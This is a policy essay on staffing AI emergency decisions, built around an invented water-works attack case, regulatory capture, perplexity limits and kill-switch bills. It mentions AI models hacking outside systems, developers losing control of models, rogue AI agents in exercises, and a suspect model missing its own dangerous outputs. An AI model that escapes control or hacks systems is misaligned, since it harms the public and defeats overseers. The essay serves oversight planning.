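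The board helped to produce a voluntary framework in November 2024 that set out what developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each be responsible for. Two months later, the new administration dismissed its members along with the department's other advisers. The board never handled an emergency, and it would have been awkward to use in one. Five chief executives are hard to get onto a call at short notice, and they would probably have had to ask their engineers for the answers.

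In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI and by then an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted their advice on adopting technology, so this was not an emergency arrangement.

Unlike experts reached by a hurried phone call, reservists can be vetted by the Army, which can also get to know them in advance. But OpenAI and Palantir sell to the military. A reservist can stay out of decisions on the employer's contracts and still encourage the Army to want the kind of product the employer makes, much as the dollar-a-year men could in wartime Washington. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether the four reservists have helped.

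The British Prime Minister's AI advisers have had different kinds of ties to the technology industry. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's plan for AI and became Keir Starmer's adviser on it in January 2025, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in technology start-ups. He left the post that summer. Jade Leung of AISI, the current adviser, previously worked at OpenAI.

An investor in many small companies gains little from a decision about any one of them, but he may gain from a policy that favours the whole industry, and recusal does not address that interest. A former employee who has given up her shares may have no financial interest but still share her old colleagues' assumptions. In an emergency involving a single developer, the investor's interest would probably be a smaller problem than the former employee's assumptions, unless he had invested in that developer.

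### What the research on influence has found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), the best-known study of capture in AI policy, predates all the 2026 arrangements. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy and how they did it.

Fifteen of the 17 experts described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven thought the industry's status affected officials' views, which is part of what Kwak means by cultural capture. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

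These numbers show how many people raised a subject, not how much influence the companies had. Seventeen interviews are too few to represent the field, and experts who study capture may be quicker to see it. Still, agenda-setting's place as the most common subject is informative, because its equivalent in an emergency is influencing which options decision-makers consider.

*Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, examined how the EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found that the companies making the models were invited to special workshops with the drafters, while other participants had more limited ways to contribute. Both groups were already critics of the industry, and there is an innocent reason to hold extra meetings with the companies that have to follow the code. But anyone who attends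 such meetings hears the questions earlier and can correct the answers.

The businesses' comments that Tran and colleagues studied contained little evidence for their length, so the organisations with the most private knowledge shared little of it in writing. They may have been saving it for meetings, which the study did not cover, or they may have thought it too sensitive to publish. Either way, an emergency body should not expect developers to volunteer their best evidence and will have to ask for particular records.

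Wei and colleagues themselves call industry participation an important part of policymaking. A developer that says a deadline is impossible may simply be right about its own systems. The June order took more than two weeks to undo, which gives some idea of the harm that leaving the developer out can do.

### A limit measured in perplexity

Companies can also influence an emergency decision years in advance by choosing the measure that will trigger it. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported.

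They suggest measuring perplexity, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As a language model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Suppose it gave the three words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, the model's typical probability for the right word. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

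The measure is attractive because it is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve, and anyone with access to the model and the text can compute it quickly. A test of hacking, by contrast, stops being informative once every new model passes it.

Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting the next word of a novel. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more dangerous through reinforcement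 learning.

A company could also game its perplexity score fairly easily. Perplexity depends on the text being tested, so a company near its limit could train its model a little less on that kind of writing. An agreed set of secret test passages would reduce the problem, but somebody would have to choose them and keep them secret.

A competitor's public response to OpenAI is useful because each company has a reason to expose a measure that suits the other. But both companies also want to keep developing more capable models, and neither gains from proposing a limit that would stop them both next month. Kaplan's criticism seems right, but an official who heard only this debate might conclude that the only options were OpenAI's number or no number.

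The engine makers had a similar role in 2010, when regulators could adopt a safe level of ash only after the makers accepted it. In this case governments have an alternative, because AISI and the NSA can test whether a model can do particular harmful things, such as taking over a company network, and set a limit on that. These tests need replacing as models improve, but they measure the danger more directly.

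### Shares and resignations

A developer's employees do not all share its goals, but many own part of the company. Basu cites reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic had laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. At $1.4 trillion, an employee who owned 0.001% of OpenAI would hold $14 million in shares. If bad news about a model reduced the company's value by a tenth, that employee would lose $1.4 million, which is several years' pay even at the top of AISI's scale.

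Holding shares can also keep people quiet after they leave a company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it dropped the condition. Even without that condition, former employees may be unable to sell their shares for years, and they still have to keep the company's secrets.

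Some staff have spoken out at considerable risk to their careers. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

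People who stay can be blunt too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within ten years at above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Companies sometimes issue warnings themselves. Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law punishes companies for hiding serious risks from investors, so developers have a strong reason not to sound too reassuring in a prospectus.

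A split between an AI developer's staff and its management matters a lot to an emergency body. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside the company knew of the danger, but an official who asked only the executives might not have heard about it. Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI that afternoon, but the staff who had written the warnings could better judge whether the company's internal controls would work.

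On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI developers. People who have left can speak more freely, and ministers would find a wave of departures hard to ignore. But if many left, the staff available to answer officials' calls in an emergency would be those least inclined to worry. Those who had left would know well how the company makes decisions, but they would have no access to its logs and within a few months would know little about its newest model.

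## Designing expert seats for AI developers' staff

An emergency body can learn a lot from a developer's staff without letting them make its decision. It can ask them how likely a harm is and what would prevent it, then decide for itself how much risk justifies acting. The two jobs should be kept separate even when everyone is honest, because a company and the public can have good reasons to want different responses to the same evidence.

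### A 12-hour decision

In an invented case, an American developer calls the British government at 6 a.m. London time, 10 p.m. in San Francisco. It reports that some customers may be using its model to plan an attack on the computers that run water treatment works. An emergency body has until 6 p.m. to decide whether the model should be suspended.

Suppose a suspension would cost £100 million and prevent an attack that would cost £5 billion. Suspending is worthwhile for the public if the chance of the attack is above 2%, because 2% of £5 billion is £100 million.

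The company would bear the whole £100 million cost of suspending the model, in lost sales and refunds, but only a fifth of the harm, or £1 billion in compensation and lost customers. Suspending is therefore worthwhile for the company only if the chance of harm is above 10%. If its engineers put the chance at 5%, the expected harm is £250 million in total but £50 million for the company. Even if that estimate is honest, the company should want to keep the model running when the public should want it suspended.

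The size of the gap depends on how much of the suspension's cost and of the harm the company bears. If customers bore half the cost of the suspension, the company's threshold would fall to 5%. A company with only £500 million to lose would wait for 20%, since bankruptcy would cap its share of the harm. A company whose customers bore nearly all the cost of the suspension might suspend too readily.

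The engineers' 5% estimate is therefore useful to the body, while the company's recommendation mostly reflects the share of the costs it would pay. But the company can also influence the public's threshold for suspending. If it claimed that a suspension would cost £300 million and officials believed it, the threshold would rise to 6%, and a 5% chance would no longer justify suspending. The body should therefore get cost estimates from customers and government economists, not only from the company.

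The 5% is itself the product of several guesses, perhaps a 50% chance that the customers really are planning an attack, a 40% chance that the model's help is good enough, and a 25% chance that the water companies' defences would fail. An engineer who would rather keep the model running might say 40%, 30% and 15%. Each estimate sounds reasonable, but their product is 1.8%, just under the public's threshold. If the body asks for the three numbers separately, it can check the first with the police, the second with government testers and the third with the water companies.

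Suppose the company also had the cheaper option of blocking the suspect accounts for £20 million. The table gives the expected costs of each response if the chance of an attack is 5%.

| Response | Expected cost to everyone | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | £250 million | £50 million |
| Block accounts, if this averts 80% of the harm | £70 million | £30 million |
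| Block accounts, if this averts 40% of the harm | £170 million | £50 million |
| Suspend the model | £100 million | £100 million |

If blocking works well, it is the best choice for both the public and the company. If it averts less than about 68% of the harm, the public should prefer a suspension, but the company still would not. The best choice for the public therefore depends heavily on how easily blocked customers could open new accounts, and the company knows most about that.

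### What published plans ask of companies

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) would have developers announce how they will test their models, which abilities would trigger a stronger response, and what security measures would follow, then run the tests at set intervals. Regular testing by the people who know the model best is valuable, but a company that chose its own trigger in the water case would choose 10%. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues add in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one.

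RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures, practise them and prepare ways to contain a model. It also suggests that governments consider making companies report incidents.

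*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency coordinate the containment of AI incidents, with extensive access to the affected system. Companies would decide in advance what counts as an incident and promptly report any that occurred.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a similar case in a September 2025 report. According to Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre wanted the government to be able to demand information from AI companies in a crisis, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular exercises. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that officials might otherwise pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". In the water case, finding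 that out could take up most of the 12 hours.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour RAND exercises with people who might have to handle an AI emergency. Players acted as the US President's security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. Players noted that most AI talent works for private companies, and some wanted a "rapid partnership mechanism with AI labs", though they were unsure what form it should take.

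The listed players were current and former officials and researchers, none of them developers' staff, so the exercises couldn't show how officials would respond to an engineer in the room who argued against a shutdown. The players also badly wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the right response to an attack by China would have been wrong for one by a rogue AI. In a real emergency, every developer would have a stake in the answer, since each would prefer the agents to have come from another developer's model.

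American politicians have focused on the power to shut a model down. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In November a panel convened by California's governor recommended giving the state the power to stop dangerous systems when companies refuse to act, and making independent testing mandatory (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

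A day later, three members of Congress released the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would create emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The trade blog Bureau of AI pointed out in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that neither the California summary nor the SAFE AI Act summary specified what evidence would justify using the power, and that neither proposal was law yet.

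These plans cover how to get information from companies more fully than where the companies' staff should be while officials decide. Unless someone settles the staff's place beforehand, whoever runs the meeting will have to improvise.

### Before the call

The first step is a roster of named people at each developer, with deputies who can answer at night. It should list them by job, because the body will need someone who reads the usage logs, someone who trained the model, someone who built its safeguards and someone who can switch off parts of the model. It should also include staff who have written internal safety warnings, because if the company alone chooses whom to send, it may send only people who share the executives' view.

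Security vetting can take months, so it has to come first. The terms of the seat should also be put in writing before an emergency. They would cover each expert's shares and past employers, what the expert must keep secret, and a promise from the company not to punish honest answers. They should also say that the expert will leave before the decision, so that nobody has to ask an engineer to go at a tense moment.

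*Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an article in Open Forum, argues that developers and the country's crisis coordinators should be in contact before a crisis begins. The British think tank Chatham House (2026) recommends channels between technical experts, modelled partly on the "red phones" of the Cold War. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House's finding that governments built their networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, although it would have been better to have them beforehand.

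Mengesha and colleagues also listed 65 capabilities that a government might need in an AI crisis, such as containing a model that is already in use. They rated 13 of these against a range of scenarios and judged that all but one would usually need advance preparation. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI required 12 of the 13 at once. The ratings are the researchers' own and are meant to be illustrative, but they suggest that a phone list alone will not be enough.

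Exercises are a good way to find the gaps. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, suggests that companies share their own scenarios of how things could go wrong for governments to use in response plans and exercises. Officials would then learn what to ask for, but they would also get to know the company's staff, which is how cultural capture can begin. At least one person who stays for the real decision should therefore have had little to do with the exercises.

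### The first nine hours

By 7 a.m. in the water case, the body should have sent the company written questions, because a company that writes its own briefing can leave out whatever nobody has thought to ask about. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is a useful guide to what to ask. It sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, beginning with whether AI was a cause. An incident is escalated immediately, even without confirmed harm, if the model has helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have got out, or if the developer has lost control of it.

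An engineer can answer most such questions without recommending anything. In the water case, the body might ask how many accounts are involved, what output they received from the model, when the company first noticed, and how long each way of stopping them would take. It should also ask what else the engineer would want to know in the body's place, because officials will have missed something.

The company should supply the records behind each answer. If it says only 14 accounts are involved, officials need the logs for those accounts and for a sample of others that they choose themselves. Otherwise they can check only the evidence the company picked. Sampling also limits how many innocent customers' conversations the government reads. The company would also have to give government testers the model, including a version with its safeguards off.

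The company may refuse, or say the logs are still on their way. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups wrote that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. A legal power to demand records would help, but a court might not enforce it by 6 p.m. The body can also announce in advance that it will assume the highest plausible chance of harm for any number the company fails to support by 9 a.m., which gives an honest company a strong reason to provide its evidence quickly.

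A harder problem is that the company might never have called. At a 5% chance of an attack, keeping quiet costs it £50 million on average, while reporting and being suspended costs £100 million. A £100 million fine for concealment would make reporting the less expensive choice only if the company thought it more likely than not that it would be caught. In 95% of cases there would be no attack, and perhaps only its own staff would ever know what it had concealed. This is a good reason for the whistleblower channels that Somani and colleagues recommend. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also wants Congress to protect AI whistleblowers.

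The government could instead make reporting cheaper. If it paid £80 million of the cost of the suspension, the company's threshold would drop to 2%, the same as the public's. But taxpayers would resent this, and developers would have less reason to build safe models. A better incentive may be for officials to build a record of using smaller measures when they work. If the company expects officials to block accounts effectively instead of suspending the whole model, reporting costs it £30 million on average, which is less than staying silent.

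From 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., government staff should test the claims that matter most. They could ask the model for the same help the customers got and show the results to water engineers, or open new accounts to see whether the block holds. Few governments could do this well today. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to let the US testing centre advise senior officials and developers directly and to give it at least $84 million a year, which is less than the invented suspension would cost.

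If an attack could begin at any moment, the body can pause the model while it spends six hours testing for better evidence. If the £100 million covers a two-week suspension and the cost builds up evenly, a 12-hour pause costs less than £4 million. The cost would be higher if hospitals or power companies rely on the model and have no backup, so the body needs a list of critical users beforehand. With only one hour to decide, it would have to skip the tests, pause the model if the company's own estimate was above 2%, and check the evidence afterwards.

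### The last three hours

The company's staff should present their evidence at about 3 p.m., with government testers there to challenge it. They should explain how each option would work in practice and what else it would switch off. By 5 p.m. they should leave, as an adviser does under partial recusal.

If the body sends the developers' staff away, its officials might misunderstand a technical point or write an order that does more than they intend, as may have happened when the US government's rule about foreigners forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. The body can call an engineer with a question of fact and record the answer. After it decides, it should also show an engineer the draft order and ask what the order would switch off. The engineer can correct the wording but should not be able to reopen the decision.

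One named official should then decide. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, explained that government departments hold the statutory powers, so a crisis response has to work through them. The official should probably be the minister whose department has the relevant power. That minister is easy to identify for a flood, but an AI model that helps people attack waterworks might concern the departments for technology, the environment and security. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, and suggest that this would cost little.

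The minister should give written reasons that include the chance of harm they accepted, the source of that estimate, the threshold they used, the options they rejected and who attended. Other people can dispute a statement such as "We accepted a 5% chance, and our threshold was 2%". Such a statement also makes it harder for the minister to say later that the experts decided.

Some of the reasons may have to stay secret, because publishing them could show other attackers what to try. But the minister can usually publish the threshold and the list of attendees the same evening, since neither would help an attacker. A parliamentary committee cleared to read secret documents could see the rest within days, and a date could be set for reconsidering whether to publish it.

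In this case, the British minister may have no power to suspend the model, because the company and its data centres may be in the US. MPs have proposed letting ministers close data centres that host AI during a catastrophic emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. This would do little about a model running in Virginia. The minister could ask the company, ask Washington, or try to block access from Britain, though determined attackers could get around a block. Players in the RAND exercises saw a similar problem with imported robots, which the US could shut down only with help from foreign manufacturers.

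A government that spends a lot on AI could write a temporary suspension clause into its contracts with developers. It could also agree with the US government on whose tests each will accept, because repeating every test in a second country would use up the day. Neither arrangement would bind a company that doesn't sell to the British government and has a more sympathetic government at home. Even then, the evidence would help the minister warn the water companies and tell them what to disconnect.

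### Who should fill the seats

The people who know most about the model have the most reason to keep it running, but the alternatives have weaknesses too.

| Candidate | What they could add in the water case | What could bias or limit them | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected company's staff | Logs, details of the model's training, ways to block or suspend it | Their shares, jobs and loyalty to colleagues | Witness |
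| Rivals' staff | Whether the same requests work on other models | Hope of new customers, fear of being next | Witness |
| Former staff | Which records exist and who inside would know | Unsold shares, old friendships or a grievance | Adviser, if they hold no shares |
| Academics | A check on the methods and the reasoning | Industry funding, little access to the newest models | Adviser |
| Government testers | Results that do not depend on the company's word | Hopes of an industry job, fear of blame | Adviser who stays for the decision |

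Rivals have the knowledge to criticise a developer's model and could win customers if it were suspended, but they may still oppose a suspension because it would set a precedent. Suppose a rival expects to gain £20 million in new business, but thinks the precedent makes a suspension of its own model, which would cost it £100 million, 30 percentage points more likely. On average it would lose £30 million from the precedent, so it too would prefer the government not to suspend the model. A second expert who has the same bias as the first adds little or nothing, however confident they both sound.

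Developers do not oppose every restriction. In September 2026, major developers backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). But a slowdown that applies to every company leaves each in roughly the same competitive position, while a suspension applies to only one. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a company with duties to its shareholders cannot bear the cost of such a restriction alone, and note that Anthropic's safety policy now makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

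With different numbers, the rival would want the suspension, and officials will seldom know which outcome it prefers. They can avoid this problem by asking the rival only for facts. The most useful fact is whether the attackers could get the same help from the rival's model. If the attackers could easily switch, suspending the first model might avert only £1 billion of harm, and the public's threshold would rise to 10%. The rival has a reason to say that its model would refuse, since officials may otherwise want to suspend that model too, but government testers can check by trying it.

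Former staff are most useful early in the day, when officials are deciding what to request. They can tell officials that a particular team keeps a particular log, which an outsider would not guess. Academics may be better in the afternoon, when someone needs to ask whether 20 test runs are enough to support a conclusion. They could review the calculation without having seen the model before.

It would be hard to fill all five rows of the table for every kind of emergency. Perhaps a dozen people understand both a new model and the controls of a water works, and half of them may work for the company. The body can partly solve this by splitting the question, as it did with the 5%, so that no one needs to be an expert in both. It can also recruit from abroad if the vetting rules allow. If only the company's staff can answer some part of the question, the minister should hear that plainly, along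 with how far the decision depends on their answer.

### AI models as advisers

The body may also want advice from AI, since a model can read hundreds of thousands of log entries in an afternoon and a few people cannot. Mengesha and colleagues tried using language models to rate how useful different government powers would be in a crisis, because experts' time was the main limit on their work. They warn that such ratings first need checking against experts' judgments. An emergency body would have to do this before an emergency, using past incidents where people already know the answer.

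The best models come from the developers that the body is trying not to depend on. If officials used the suspect model to read its own logs, it might miss a dangerous answer for the same reason that it gave one. A rival developer's model would be better, but two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and the rival would control the service the officials were using. Running an openly available model on the government's own machines would avoid that outside control, but the model would be some months behind the best.

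In the water case, the body could sensibly have two models from different developers sort the logs separately. Staff would then read every conversation that either model flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. If they found something dangerous in the sample, the body would know that its 5% figure was probably too low.

Some defenders may be using the suspect model too. Players in the RAND exercises expected to need AI to defend against attacks by AI, and wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly. If the water companies' security teams rely on the model the minister is about to suspend, losing it could weaken their defences on the night of the attack. The body should ask the companies whether they do before 5 p.m., because the developer's staff might be able to keep the model running for those teams alone.
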